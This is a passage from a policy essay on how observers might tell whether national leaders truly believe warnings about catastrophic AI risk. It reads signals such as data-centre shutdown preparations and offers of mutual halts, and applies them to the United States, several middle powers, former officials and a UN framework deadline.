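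Some other actions would be much stronger evidence of what a leader believes. Suppose 40 per cent of leaders who believed the warnings would order officials to prepare to shut down their own country's data centres in an emergency, but only 5 per cent of the others would. Learning of such an order would raise the observer's estimate that the leader believes the warnings from 50 to 89 per cent. The most useful signs are therefore actions that make sense to a frightened leader whatever rivals do, but seem pointless to a sceptic.

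| What to watch | A leader who doubts the danger | A leader who believes in it but feels trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Inexpensive safeguards at home | Leaves them voluntary | Makes them law |
| Offers to a rival | Makes none, or demands that only the rival stop | Offers to stop if the rival does, with inspections |
| Public money for frontier AI | Attaches few conditions | Limits automated research in return |
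| A fall in the political cost of acting | Carries on as before | Acts soon afterwards |

Trump looks more like the sceptic on most of these. In September, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slower pace, which made it politically easier for him to slow down, but he promised to encourage AI and accepted a voluntary accord. He could also have offered China a mutual halt, which would not have required the United States to stop first. However, someone who believed the warnings but expected China to cheat might make no offer either, and the incident channel suggests his government has some concern about AI getting out of control.

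The middle powers are harder to judge. Norway and Finland can't do much to the American AI industry, so their preference for an international institution could reflect either real fear or ordinary caution. The Netherlands has more options because it is home to ASML. Jetten's decision to use the company's strength to build more European AI suggests preventing extinction isn't his top priority, although ASML's dependence on American parts also limits what he can do.

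People who have left government can speak more freely. Des Browne, the former British defence secretary, supports a ban that serving ministers reject. If more former leaders come out in support of a ban, that would suggest some of them had kept quiet because they were in office. It would be weaker evidence of what current leaders think, because former leaders who fear AI have more reason to speak out than those who don't.

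The next year will provide better evidence of why leaders have held back. Guterres's proposed deadline for a framework falls in November 2027, during the year Britain leads the G20. By then, governments that signed the Paris Call could give inspectors legal power over domestic developers and make outside testing compulsory without American or Chinese consent. If they fail to do even that, fear of retaliation will be a much less convincing excuse.
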